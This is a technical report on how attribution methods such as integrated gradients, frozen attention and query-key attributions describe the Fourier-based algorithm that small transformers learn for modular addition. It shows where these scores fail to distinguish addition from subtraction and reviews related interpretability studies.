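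Two of the difficulties from the previous section disappear here. The two natural baselines, zero and the dataset average, are the same, because each sine and cosine averages zero over all 113 numbers. The scores also add up consistently from layer to layer, because the formula turns zero inputs into zero outputs and the intermediate features cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) average zero too.

The choice of method can also affect the attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so with a zero baseline, x gets 100/101 of the output of x¹⁰⁰y. The Shapley value, which switches components on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives x and y half each. In the Clock formula every exponent is 1, so the two methods agree. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes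 the output back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant, can also split a product equally between its two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes a version for transformers that uses this rule.

### Six ways to make 5

On the twelve-hour clock, the inputs a = 2 and b = 3 have angles of 60° and 90°, so x = (0.5, 0.866) and y = (0, 1). The right answer, 5, is at 150°. Integrated gradients gives scores of 0.125 and 0.375 to the coordinates of x, and 0 and 0.5 to those of y. The table below adds five other pairs with the same answer.

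| Pair | cos(wa) | sin(wa) | cos(wb) | sin(wb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 4 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 12 + 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 11 + 6 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 + 7 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 9 + 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The rows share nothing that would identify 5, and rows for any other answer would also add up to 1. Each operand's scores depend on that operand alone. For example, 2 gets 0.125 and 0.375 whatever we add to it, which makes its contribution look independent of b.

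In fact, a function with no interaction between the operands gets the same scores:

R = ½(x₁² + x₂² + y₁² + y₂²)

For both R and the right answer's logit, integrated gradients from zero gives x₁ a score of ½x₁² and scores the other three coordinates the same way. The two therefore have identical scores on every pair, and both always equal 1. But Q multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, the multiplication that makes modular addition work, and R never does. For a wrong candidate c, x₁ gets ½cos(wa)·cos(w(c−b)), which depends on both operands. A researcher who attributed only the right answer's logit, a common choice of target, would not see this dependence.

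Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of ambiguity is widespread. For any complete and linear method and any moderately rich class of models, infinitely many pairs of models have the same attribution but respond differently when a feature changes. Without further assumptions, someone who sees only the scores cannot be sure of predicting that response better than random guessing would. The theorem describes the worst case and does not cover very simple classes, such as linear models.

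The Clock formula provides examples of two mistakes in reading attribution scores. The first is to assume that raising a feature with a positive score raises the output. In 12 + 5, cos(wb) is −0.866 and scores 0.375, but the derivative is also −0.866, so raising the feature lowers the logit. The second is to assume that a score of zero means the output is insensitive to the feature. For the pair 2 + 3 and the wrong candidate 2, cos(wb) scores zero because its value is zero, but the derivative is 1, the largest it can be.

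### Attributing the intermediate features

Scores between layers might show more, because they concern the step where the multiplication happens. The intermediate features are

cos(w(a+b)) = x₁y₁ − x₂y₂

sin(w(a+b)) = x₁y₂ + x₂y₁

Integrated gradients splits each product equally between its two factors. For the cosine, x₁ and y₁ each get ½x₁y₁, and x₂ and y₂ each get −½x₂y₂. For the sine, x₁ and y₂ each get ½x₁y₂, and x₂ and y₁ each get ½x₂y₁.

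An interaction graph has one number for each of these eight connections, in this case the root mean square of the connection's score. Over all the numbers on the dial, cos² and sin² both average ½. Since a and b vary independently, the square of a score such as ½x₁y₁ averages ¼ · ½ · ½ = 1/16, so its root mean square is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the other seven connections.

The edges remain equal if we rotate the sine and cosine axes for the operands or for the intermediate features. Each score still has the form ½·cos(wa + α)·cos(wb + β), where α and β are constants, so its root mean square is still 0.25.

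### Subtraction gives the same graph

Suppose that a second network computes a − b instead, with the same inputs and the same readout. Its intermediate features are

cos(w(a−b)) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂

sin(w(a−b)) = x₂y₁ − x₁y₂

The products are the same as before, except that two of the four signs have changed. Squaring removes the signs, so all eight edges are again 0.25.

The edges from the intermediate features to the logits match too. The cosine feature contributes its value times cos(wc) to the logit for c, and the sine feature contributes its value times sin(wc). In both networks, the root mean squares of these contributions are |cos(wc)|/√2 and |sin(wc)|/√2. The graphs for addition and subtraction are therefore identical from the embedding to the logits.

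Replacing the root mean square with another average would not distinguish the addition network from the subtraction network. On the dial, subtracting b is the same as adding −b, so the subtraction network's eight scores for (a, b) are exactly the addition network's scores for (a, −b). For example, 2 − 9 has the same scores as 2 + 3. Because −b runs through all the numbers as b does, the two networks produce the same rows of scores over all pairs, in a different order. The mean absolute score, the largest score and a histogram of the signed scores are therefore the same for both. The plain average is zero for every edge in both networks.

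Some formulas with the same graph compute neither the sum nor the difference. Combining cos(w(a−b)) with sin(w(a+b)) also gives eight edges of 0.25. For 2 and 3, this formula gives (0.866, 0.5), the coordinates of 1, although the sum is 5 and the difference is 11. All 16 ways of choosing the signs of the four products give the same edges, and eight of them mix the sum and the difference in this way.

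### Pooling the two positions

The eight edges treat cos(wa) and cos(wb) as separate nodes. In a transformer, a and b are at different token positions but share an embedding table, so the same direction in the activations holds cos(wa) at one position and cos(wb) at the other. Bushnaq and colleagues use one node for both. Their attribution formula adds the scores from all input positions before squaring and averaging.

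For addition, the pooled score from the cosine node to the feature cos(w(a+b)) is ½x₁y₁ + ½x₁y₁ = x₁y₁, with a root mean square of 0.5. The sine node contributes −x₂y₂ to the same feature, also with a root mean square of 0.5. For sin(w(a+b)), the cosine node contributes ½x₁y₂ + ½x₂y₁, which is half the feature and has a root mean square of ½ · 1/√2, about 0.354. The sine node contributes the same amount.

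| Pooled edge | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine node to cosine of the result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sine node to cosine of the result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine node to sine of the result | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Sine node to sine of the result | 0.354 | 0.354 |

For subtraction, the first two pooled scores are x₁y₁ and x₂y₂, and the last two are both ½sin(w(a−b)), so the root mean squares are the same as for addition. Bushnaq and colleagues draw the edges of their modular addition graphs with widths proportional to the squared scores. Drawn this way, the first two edges would be twice as wide as the other two for both tasks.

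Unlike the separate edges, pooled edges depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the embedding axes by 22.5° and leave the intermediate axes alone, all four edges for addition become 0.433, while those for subtraction stay at 0.5 and 0.354. The graphs now differ, but only someone who already knew the axes' angles could identify the task from the difference. Subtraction also gives four edges of 0.433 if we rotate its intermediate axes by 45°. In general, subtraction can produce every set of pooled edges that addition can, with a different choice of axes. A method that finds its axes from the data may produce axes at any angle, and Bushnaq and colleagues leave the angle out of their labels.

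Their labels do contain other information about the function. They label each node with the main terms of the Fourier transform of its activations, such as cos(7x + 7y), where x and y are the operands. A subtraction network would have nodes with 7x − 7y instead, so a reader could tell the two networks apart from their labels. But that information comes from the activations, and researchers could get it without computing attributions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that attribution graphs for language models track how strongly nodes influence each other but don't represent the functional relationship between them.

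### What the averaged graph does show

In the full formula, which has several frequencies, each frequency has its own four inputs and two intermediate features. The derivative of one frequency's features with respect to another's inputs is exactly zero, so the attribution graph splits into separate blocks with eight edges each. Someone who did not know the algorithm could see from the graph that the frequencies do not mix until the logits.

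The graph also shows which frequencies matter and by how much. If a frequency has weight α in the logits, the root mean square score from any of its four inputs to any single logit is α/4, so ranking frequencies by score ranks them by weight. A frequency absent from the logits scores zero. The embedding alone would be misleading, because in the trained network it also contains the sixth frequency, which Nanda and colleagues did not count as key.

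Both operands have nonzero edges of equal size, so the graph rules out a network that ignores one of them. It also rules out some ways of combining them, such as using just the sums x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂ as the intermediate features, which would make four of the eight edges zero in these axes.

These facts about the algorithm's wiring would save a researcher much work. With five key frequencies, for example, the search for a formula would shrink from one problem with twenty inputs to five problems with four inputs each. But the researcher would still have to solve each small problem, since the edges don't show which products to form or which signs to give them.

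### Signed scores on single inputs

Before averaging, the scores still have their signs. For a = 2 and b = 3, integrated gradients gives the following scores for the intermediate features.

| Edge | Addition | Subtraction | Root mean square, either task |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(wa) to cosine | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| sin(wa) to cosine | −0.433 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| cos(wb) to cosine | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| sin(wb) to cosine | −0.433 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
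| cos(wa) to sine | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| sin(wa) to sine | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| cos(wb) to sine | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| sin(wb) to sine | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The signed scores distinguish addition from subtraction. For addition, they sum to (−0.866, 0.5), the position of 5, and for subtraction, they sum to (0.866, −0.5), the position of 11.

If we attribute the logit for each network's correct answer instead of its intermediate features, the signs no longer distinguish subtraction from addition. The gradient of that logit in the subtraction network is also x for the first operand and y for the second, so 2 − 3 gets the scores 0.125, 0.375, 0 and 0.5, just like 2 + 3.

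Even for the intermediate features, the sign of a score means little without the values of the operands. The score from sin(wa) to the cosine is −0.433 for 2 + 3 and 0.433 for 2 + 9, because sin(wb) has opposite signs at b = 3 and b = 9. A researcher has to compare the score with the signs of sin(wa) and sin(wb) on the same input to learn that the formula contains a minus sign.

A table of every score and its input would contain enough information to predict the network's answers. By completeness, the four scores for each intermediate feature add up to its value, and the two values give the position of the answer on the dial. For modulus 113, this table would have 12,769 · 8 = 102,152 entries for each frequency. A list of the two features' values on every pair would predict the answers equally well with 25,538 entries.

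Four products describe the whole table. For every pair, the score from cos(wa) to the cosine is ½·cos(wa)·cos(wb), and three similar products cover the other entries. To find these products, a researcher would have to fit functions of a and b to the columns of scores, for example with a Fourier transform. Nanda and colleagues found the products by applying that transform directly to the activations, without attribution scores.

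## What changes when the multiplication is done by attention and ReLU neurons?

A transformer has no component that simply multiplies two numbers. In the public modular addition network, the products in the formula could come from attention heads or ReLU neurons. An attention head can multiply because its weights and the vectors it copies both depend on the operands. A ReLU neuron can multiply because cutting off the negative part of a sum of two waves leaves a mixture that includes their product. Attribution scores behave differently in the two cases.

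### What the four attention heads do

An attention head gives each position a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The score is the dot product of a query vector, computed at the position where the head writes its output, and a key vector, computed at the position being scored. In the modular addition network, the query comes from the "=" sign and never changes, so the score for a is a constant for its position plus a function of a. Nanda and colleagues treat this function as a lookup table with 113 entries. In each of the four heads, a single wave, F·cos(wa) + G·sin(wa), explains 92% to 99% of the table's variance.

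The head uses the same table for b. Because "=" gets almost no weight itself, the weights on a and b add up to 1, and they depend only on the difference between the two scores. To a good approximation,

weight on a = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

| | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 35 | 42 | 52 | 42 |
| α | −0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.26 |
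| β | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Variance explained | 99.03% | 98.49% | 99.07% | 97.91% |

With two positions, the softmax is an S-shaped curve, and the score differences run from about −5 to 5, far enough to reach its flat ends. Even so, a straight line fits surprisingly well. It explains 97.5% of the variance, and replacing the curve with it lowers the loss from 2.41·10⁻⁷ to 2.12·10⁻⁷. But the line doesn't approximate the curve's derivative well, because the curve's slope falls from 0.25 in the middle to only 0.0066 at a difference of 5. For the most extreme pairs, a gradient therefore reflects little of the operands' effect on the weight.

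Heads 0 and 2 copy sines and cosines of almost exactly the frequency that determines their attention weights. Multiplying these weights by the copied values gives products such as cos(wa)·sin(wb). Heads 1 and 3 both copy all five key frequencies in nearly identical amounts, and the coefficients in their attention weights are almost exactly opposite. Their weights on a therefore add up to about 1, as do their weights on b, so together the two heads add a plain copy of each operand's vector. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads make up for it.

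These coefficients imply that attention does only part of the multiplication. Heads 0 and 2 supply products at frequencies 35 and 52, while any products from heads 1 and 3 nearly cancel. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the neurons receive little more than a sum, so they must do the multiplication.

Studies of other networks give similar evidence. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a network with trained attention that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock. For the neurons of one frequency, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in their inputs, as they would if attention had only added the embeddings. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a transformer that adds numbers given either directly or as the values of variables. In that transformer, the query-key computation finds the operands, and the addition happens afterwards in the copied vectors and the neurons.

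### A simplified head

The effect on attribution scores is easiest to see in an attention head with one frequency and one coefficient. This head and its scores are original to this report. As before, x₁ and x₂ are the cosine and sine for a, and y₁ and y₂ are those for b. The weight on a is ½ + γ(x₁ − y₁), and the weight on b is ½ − γ(x₁ − y₁). With γ = ¼, roughly the size of α in the table, the weights stay between 0 and 1.

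Suppose first that the head copies the cosines. Its output is

(½ + γ(x₁ − y₁))·x₁ + (½ − γ(x₁ − y₁))·y₁

= ½(x₁ + y₁) + γ(x₁ − y₁)²

= ½(x₁ + y₁) + γx₁² + γy₁² − 2γx₁y₁

The last term is a product of the two operands' cosines.

Researchers who compute attributions in language models often use frozen attention, which means treating the attention weights as constants when taking gradients. The head is then linear, and the score of x₁ is its weight times its value:

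½x₁ + γx₁² − γx₁y₁

Integrated gradients from zero, with the weights free to vary, gives x₁ all of ½x₁, all of γx₁² and half of −2γx₁y₁. Freezing the weights gives the same scores for both x₁ and y₁, so someone who compared the two methods could conclude that freezing loses nothing.

But the scores agree only because the head treats the two cosines symmetrically, and neither score shows where the attention weight came from. With frozen attention, the −γx₁y₁ term in x₁'s score arises because the head copies x₁ with a weight that y₁ reduces. With integrated gradients, half of the term comes from that effect, and the other half arises because the head copies y₁ with a weight that x₁ reduces.

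The agreement disappears if the same head copies the sines instead. The output is then

½(x₂ + y₂) + γ(x₁ − y₁)(x₂ − y₂)

= ½(x₂ + y₂) + γ(x₁x₂ + y₁y₂) − γ(x₁y₂ + x₂y₁)

The last bracket is sin(w(a+b)), one of the two intermediate features in the algorithm. It depends on x₁ and y₁, which set the attention weights. When those weights are frozen, x₁ and y₁ both get an attribution score of zero on every pair.

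On the twelve-hour clock, a = 12 and b = 9 give x = (1, 0) and y = (0, −1). With γ = ¼, the weight on a is 0.75 and the output is 0.75·0 + 0.25·(−1) = −0.25.

| Method | cos(wa) | sin(wa) | cos(wb) | sin(wb) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| Gradient times activation, weights free | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

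When attention is frozen, the operand a gets no score, even though it halves the output by drawing attention weight away from b. If cos(wa) were zero, both weights would be ½ and the output would be −0.5. A completeness check does not detect that a's effect is missing, because the scores still add up to the output.

Integrated gradients gives x₁ a small score, ½γx₁(x₂ − y₂). Its root mean square over all pairs is 0.077, compared with 0.362 for x₂. In an interaction graph, the edges from the cosines would be about a fifth as wide as those from the sines. A threshold at a quarter of the widest edge would delete the cosine edges, even though there would be no multiplication without the cosines.

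### Query-key attributions

Frozen attention is common in attribution graphs, which show signed scores between features for one prompt. Researchers usually compute these graphs on a simplified version of the model that replaces the layers of neurons with transcoders, which are sparse substitutes trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Freezing attention keeps the interactions between features linear, but the graph then cannot show why a head copied from one position and not another.

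*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), addresses this gap. In one example, a prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it did not show how the model had found that word.

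Their method uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a dot product. If the vectors at both positions are sums of features, multiplying out the dot product gives one term for every pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this as

score = Σ zᵢ·zⱼ·sᵢⱼ + bias terms

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, zⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position, and sᵢⱼ is a fixed number computed from the head's weights. Kamath and colleagues call the terms query-key attributions and list them by size. They get the features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features, and they include an error term for whatever the autoencoder misses. They also record how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, which they call head loadings.

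In an arithmetic example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. At the token "23", a feature for numbers five apart interacts with the feature for "5" at the second operand. This raises the attention score in heads that respond to matching properties and lowers it in heads that respond to mismatches. They found no clear sign that the model first computed the sum and then compared it with 23. For a similar question about the colour of a banana, they changed the query features feeding these heads, which redirected the attention and flipped the answer from yes to no. That intervention is better evidence for the mechanism than the list of feature interactions alone.

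Applied to the simplified head, the method would recover part of what freezing removes. The query is constant, so the double sum becomes a single sum over the features of one operand. The score for a has one varying term, a multiple of cos(wa), and the score for b has the same multiple of cos(wb). The method would therefore show the cosines setting the attention weights, even in the head that copies sines. Because sᵢⱼ is fixed, the term and its coefficient together give a formula for the score that holds for every input. In this network, that formula is the wave that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the lookup table.

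The weights are harder to recover because they depend on how the two scores compare. The weight on a falls when cos(wb) rises, but cos(wb) is not in the list for a. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain this competition between positions. They can inspect the terms at every position by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that mattered because they drew weight to other positions.

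The products would not appear in the lists either, because the query-key attributions cover only the score and the head loadings cover only the copied sine. To get x₁y₂, a researcher has to write the attention weight as a function of the operands, multiply it by the copied values and expand the result. Recognising −γ(x₁y₂ + x₂y₁) as the sine of a summed angle then requires a trigonometric identity that the lists do not contain.

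### Sorting the neurons

Of the 512 neurons after attention, 433 closely follow a single key frequency, and 44 of those follow frequency 14. The weights from those 44 neurons to the logits also contain only the sine and cosine of frequency 14. The network thus processes each frequency in its own group of neurons, except for the 79 neurons that fit a single frequency less well.

Attribution scores are well suited to finding such groups. The logits are very nearly a weighted sum of the neuron activations, so a neuron's share of a logit is its activation times its output weight. Gradient times activation and integrated gradients from zero both give this share, and the shares add up to approximately the full logit. Without knowing the algorithm, a researcher could attribute the neurons to the Fourier features, sort them by frequency and measure how much each group contributes to each answer.

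The difficulty is in explaining why the shares within a group add up to cos(w(a+b−c)), because no individual share has that form. An original example with eight neurons shows this. Each neuron has a phase φ, one of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°. Its activation is

ReLU[½cos(wa + φ) + ½cos(wb + φ)]

and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + 2φ). For 2 + 3 on the twelve-hour clock, the shares are as follows.

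| Phase | Activation | Share of logit 4 | Share of logit 5 | Share of logit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.250 | −0.125 | −0.217 | −0.250 |
| 225° | 0.483 | −0.418 | −0.241 | 0 |
| 270° | 0.933 | 0.467 | 0.808 | 0.933 |
| 315° | 0.837 | 0.724 | 0.418 | 0 |
| Other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.648 | 0.768 | 0.683 |

The right answer, 5, has the highest total, but the column of shares doesn't explain why. Two of the active neurons lower the right answer's logit. The neuron at 270° contributes more to 6 than to 5, and the one at 315° contributes more to 4 than to 5. For another pair of inputs, different neurons are active and the shares change, but the total still peaks near the sum.

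Averaging would keep some of the structure. Over all pairs, the root mean square of a neuron's share of the logit for c is proportional to |cos(wc + 2φ)|. Comparing this value across candidates would therefore reveal the output phase 2φ, but only up to half a turn. This ambiguity matters because reversing the sign of every output weight shifts all the output phases by half a turn, which leaves the widths the same but gives the right answer the lowest total instead of the highest.

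### The layer as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues explain the sum by treating it as an approximate integral. Their networks use constant attention, so each neuron receives the average of the two embeddings, as in the example. A trigonometric identity turns that average into a product:

½cos(wa + φ) + ½cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron in the group, so its size can be taken outside the sum. If it is negative, each neuron behaves like the one half a turn away, and the total does not change. What remains is a sum over neurons of ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ). With many neurons and evenly spread phases, the sum approaches an integral over φ from −π to π:

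∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a+b−c))

To check this, write u for w(a+b)/2 + φ and δ for w(a+b−c). The output weight becomes cos(2u − δ). ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos u is negative, leaving

∫ cos u·cos(2u − δ) du = ½∫ [cos(u − δ) + cos(3u − δ)] du

with u running from −π/2 to π/2. The first cosine integrates to 2cos δ and the second to −⅔cos δ. Half of their sum is ⅔cos δ.

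Each neuron therefore acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Its activation and output phase set the height, and the size of its weights sets the width. In the eight-neuron example, the integral predicts totals of 0.820 for candidate 5 and 0.710 for candidates 4 and 6, all within 10% of the actual totals. The two negative shares come from rectangles where the curve is below zero.

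The identity requires the output phase to be twice the input phase. If the two phases were equal, the same calculation would give a multiple of cos(w(a−c)) + cos(w(b−c)), which combines a and b without adding them. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, with modulus 59, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase (R² above 0.99).

Yip and colleagues ran every input through the layer and found relative errors of 0.03 to 0.05 for the four key frequencies. They also wanted a guarantee that didn't require trying every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can depart from each rectangle's height. After adding the error from imperfectly doubled phases, they got bounds of 0.48 to 0.70, where a bound of 1 would be uninformative. The time to compute such a bound grows with the number of parameters, not the number of input pairs. But the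 bounds are about ten to sixteen times as large as the errors, which Yip and colleagues attribute to an incomplete understanding of how the network spaces its rectangles.

In 100 of the 151 trained networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Within those 100, the integration errors were below 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency.

The integral argument is less certain to carry over to the public network, because that network has trained attention. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the heads supply little more than a sum, so the neurons must do much the same computation as in a network with constant attention. At 35 and 52, the neurons also receive products from heads 0 and 2, and the integral doesn't include those products.

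### Phase alignment and majority voting

He et al. reach a similar explanation after training networks with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23. They find that here, too, each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, and they call this phase alignment. The phases in each frequency group are spread almost evenly around the circle, and the neurons have similar magnitudes.

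For the theory, they replace ReLU with squaring, which makes a neuron's contribution easy to expand. Up to a constant, its share of the logit for c is

cos²(w(a−b)/2)·[cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the bracket is the wanted signal and does not depend on φ, so every neuron contributes the same amount of it. The other two terms depend on φ and cancel across a group of neurons with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

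With squaring, three neurons are enough for exact cancellation. In an example made for this report, their phases are 0°, 60° and 120°. For 2 + 3 and candidate 5, they contribute −0.217, 0 and 3.016. Each contribution includes the same signal, 0.933, and the other parts cancel in the sum. Each neuron therefore supplies a third of the total, although the scores alone would suggest that the third neuron supplied all of it.

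A substitution test by He et al. supports using squaring as a stand-in for ReLU. They took a network trained with ReLU and changed only the activation function. The network still got every answer right with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential. Accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level for 23 answers, with the identity or the cube. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part cancels when the phases are evenly spread, but the |x|/2 part does not because it is even (it has the same value at x and −x).

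The test also shows that the neurons' scores can change substantially without changing the answer. If the absolute value replaced ReLU in the eight-neuron example, the four silent neurons would become active, and their scores would rise from zero to substantial values. Each would contribute as much as the neuron half a turn away, so every total would double and the ranking of the candidates would stay the same.

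The formula also predicts errors that a list of shares would not reveal in advance. The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) equals ½ + ½cos(w(a−b)), so the signal expands to

½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c))

The wrong candidates 2a and 2b therefore get a boost half as large as the right answer's. He and colleagues prove that these false peaks remain even when every frequency is present and the phases are perfectly balanced. The network still picks the right answer because the peak there is higher.

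Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, study why training produces this arrangement, using the statistics of the training data and without assuming that Fourier features matter. They show that when the starting weights are small, the frequencies in each neuron grow almost independently. As one frequency takes over, the phases of the two sets of input weights come to add up to the output phase. If the input phases are equal, the output phase is double the input phase, as Yip and He and their colleagues observed.

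### Square waves

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and separate input weights for a and b on addition modulo 97. The input weights were close to square waves, which stay near one positive or one negative value and switch abruptly between them. He and colleagues found cosines instead in a similar design with ReLU. The output phase still equaled the sum of the two input phases.

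When a neuron's input weights form a square wave of 1s and −1s, the two inputs add up to 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU passes on only the 2. The neuron is therefore active only when a and b are both in the positive half of its wave, like a logical AND. Swaroop calculates that with random phases, a neuron's average contribution to the logit for c is (2/π²)·cos(w(a+b−c)), so the cosine in the logits comes from averaging over many neurons that are each either on or off.

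Swaroop tested the description by extracting only a frequency and three phases from each neuron and rebuilding the network from ideal waves. With square input waves and cosine output waves, the rebuilt networks got 99.92% of the validation pairs right, compared with 99.98% for the originals. Using cosines throughout gave 99.96%, so the exact shape of the wave hardly affects the answers.

Networks trained with 30% of their labels replaced by wrong ones got only 0.4% of the validation pairs right, but rebuilding them from square input waves raised accuracy to 95.8%. Their weights therefore contained the phases and frequencies needed for addition. The rebuilding shows that a usable algorithm can be extracted from a network, but it does not show that the original network's outputs follow that algorithm.

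The shape of the wave matters much more for gradients, as an original calculation shows. Swaroop's weights have a typical size of about 0.45. For half of all pairs, one operand is in the positive half of a neuron's wave and the other is in the negative half, so the inputs nearly cancel. If they add up to 0.01, the neuron is barely active, but its derivative is 1, and the operands get scores of about 0.45 and −0.45. If they add up to −0.01, the derivative and both scores are zero, even though the neuron's output is practically the same.

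Averaging does not remove these accidental differences. If all the near-cancelling pairs fall just below zero, the root mean square score from one operand to the neuron is 0.45·√¼, or about 0.23. If they all fall just above zero, it is 0.45·√¾, or about 0.39. The edge's score can therefore increase by more than two thirds while the neuron computes essentially the same AND.

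## What did integrated gradients show on trained modular addition transformers?

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues computed integrated gradients scores between the layers of five transformers trained to add modulo 113. This was an early direct test of attribution scores on networks whose algorithm researchers already knew. The scores showed which directions in the activations mattered and how few connections the networks needed, and in one model they grouped the features by frequency. But the descriptions that made the graphs of these connections readable came from a Fourier transform of the activations.

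The five networks had the same design as Nanda and colleagues' public network and differed from each other only in their random starting weights. Each trained on 30% of the pairs for 60,000 epochs, grokked after about 20,000, and ended up answering every pair correctly.

### Choosing the features

The nodes of an interaction graph should be features. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for axes in each layer's activations that represent features better than neurons do. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Their method, the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), chooses the axes in two steps.

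1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. LIB drops directions with practically no variation and rescales the others to equal variance.

2. LIB then computes the Jacobian for every input, which is the table of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to this layer's directions. A singular value decomposition of all these tables together finds the direction in which a small step changes the next layer most, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest effect, and so on. LIB turns the axes to these directions, drops those with practically no effect and scales the rest by the size of their effect.

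The second step requires the next layer's features, so the method works backwards from the output. These axes give the sparsest possible connections for a single input, but Bushnaq and colleagues call them a guess for a whole dataset and offer no proof. They used PCA alone as their baseline.

An original calculation with the exact trigonometric formula shows how the two steps differ. Over all 113 numbers, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so PCA separates frequencies that differ in strength in the embedding. If two frequencies are equally strong, a mixture such as (cos(w₁a) + cos(w₂a))/√2 has the same variance as either wave alone, so PCA may return mixtures.

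The second step separates frequencies by their weight α in the logits. After LIB has scaled the intermediate features by their effect on the logits, they are proportional to

α(x₁y₁ − x₂y₂) and α(x₁y₂ + x₂y₁)

The derivatives of this pair are α(y₁, y₂) with respect to x₁ and α(−y₂, y₁) with respect to x₂. They are perpendicular and both have length α, so a small step in any direction within this frequency has an effect of size α. A step split equally between frequencies with weights α and β has a squared effect of (α² + β²)/2, which lies between α² and β². The direction with the largest effect therefore lies within a single frequency, unless the weights are equal.

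So each step can separate frequencies that the other mixes. The second step would also remove the public network's sixth frequency, which is strong in the embedding but has little effect on the logits. Neither step determines the angle of the sine and cosine axes, because all directions within one frequency rank equally.

### From scores to modules

Bushnaq and colleagues next computed integrated gradients between the features of successive layers, choosing this method because of the axioms it satisfies. They took the root mean square of the scores to get one number per edge. The features in the graphs come from the activations after the embedding, after attention and just before the unembedding, so one set of edges spans attention and the other spans the neurons.

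To delete an edge from feature A to feature B, they computed B with A set to zero, and computed all other features in the next layer with A at its actual value. They then ran the rest of the network on these values. They deleted edges in order of score, weakest first, and searched for the smallest number of remaining edges that kept accuracy above 99.9%.

This search guards against cutting a low-scoring edge that the multiplication needs, because cutting it would lower accuracy. But it also keeps every edge with a higher score, whether or not the network needs it. A low edge count can therefore mean that the connections are sparse or that the scores rank them well.

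The last step sorts the features into modules with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method that searches a network for groups of nodes more strongly connected to each other than their total connection strengths would predict. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each edge a weight of log(E/ε), where E is its averaged score and ε is the score of the weakest necessary edge. An edge 1,000 times as strong as ε therefore counts only about ten times as much as an edge twice as strong as ε.

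### Relevance and sparsity

LIB's clearest advantage over PCA was that it left out directions the network does not use. Just before the unembedding, PCA produced many features with no connection to the output, while LIB produced none. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this failure of PCA somewhat trivial, since one could run PCA after the unembedding instead.

The layer between attention and the neurons is more informative because it can carry leftover information that later layers don't use. Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the first 25 features there in each of the five networks and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. In total, they found 14 with PCA (though their list has 15) and 3 with LIB. They describe the count as rough. It also favours LIB, because LIB uses gradients to choose which directions to keep, and gradients determine which edges appear in the graph.

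Activations alone cannot show whether a network uses the information they contain. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, raises this as a general objection to methods that look at each layer in isolation. It lists PCA on activations and gradients together as one technique that uses more of the network's structure.

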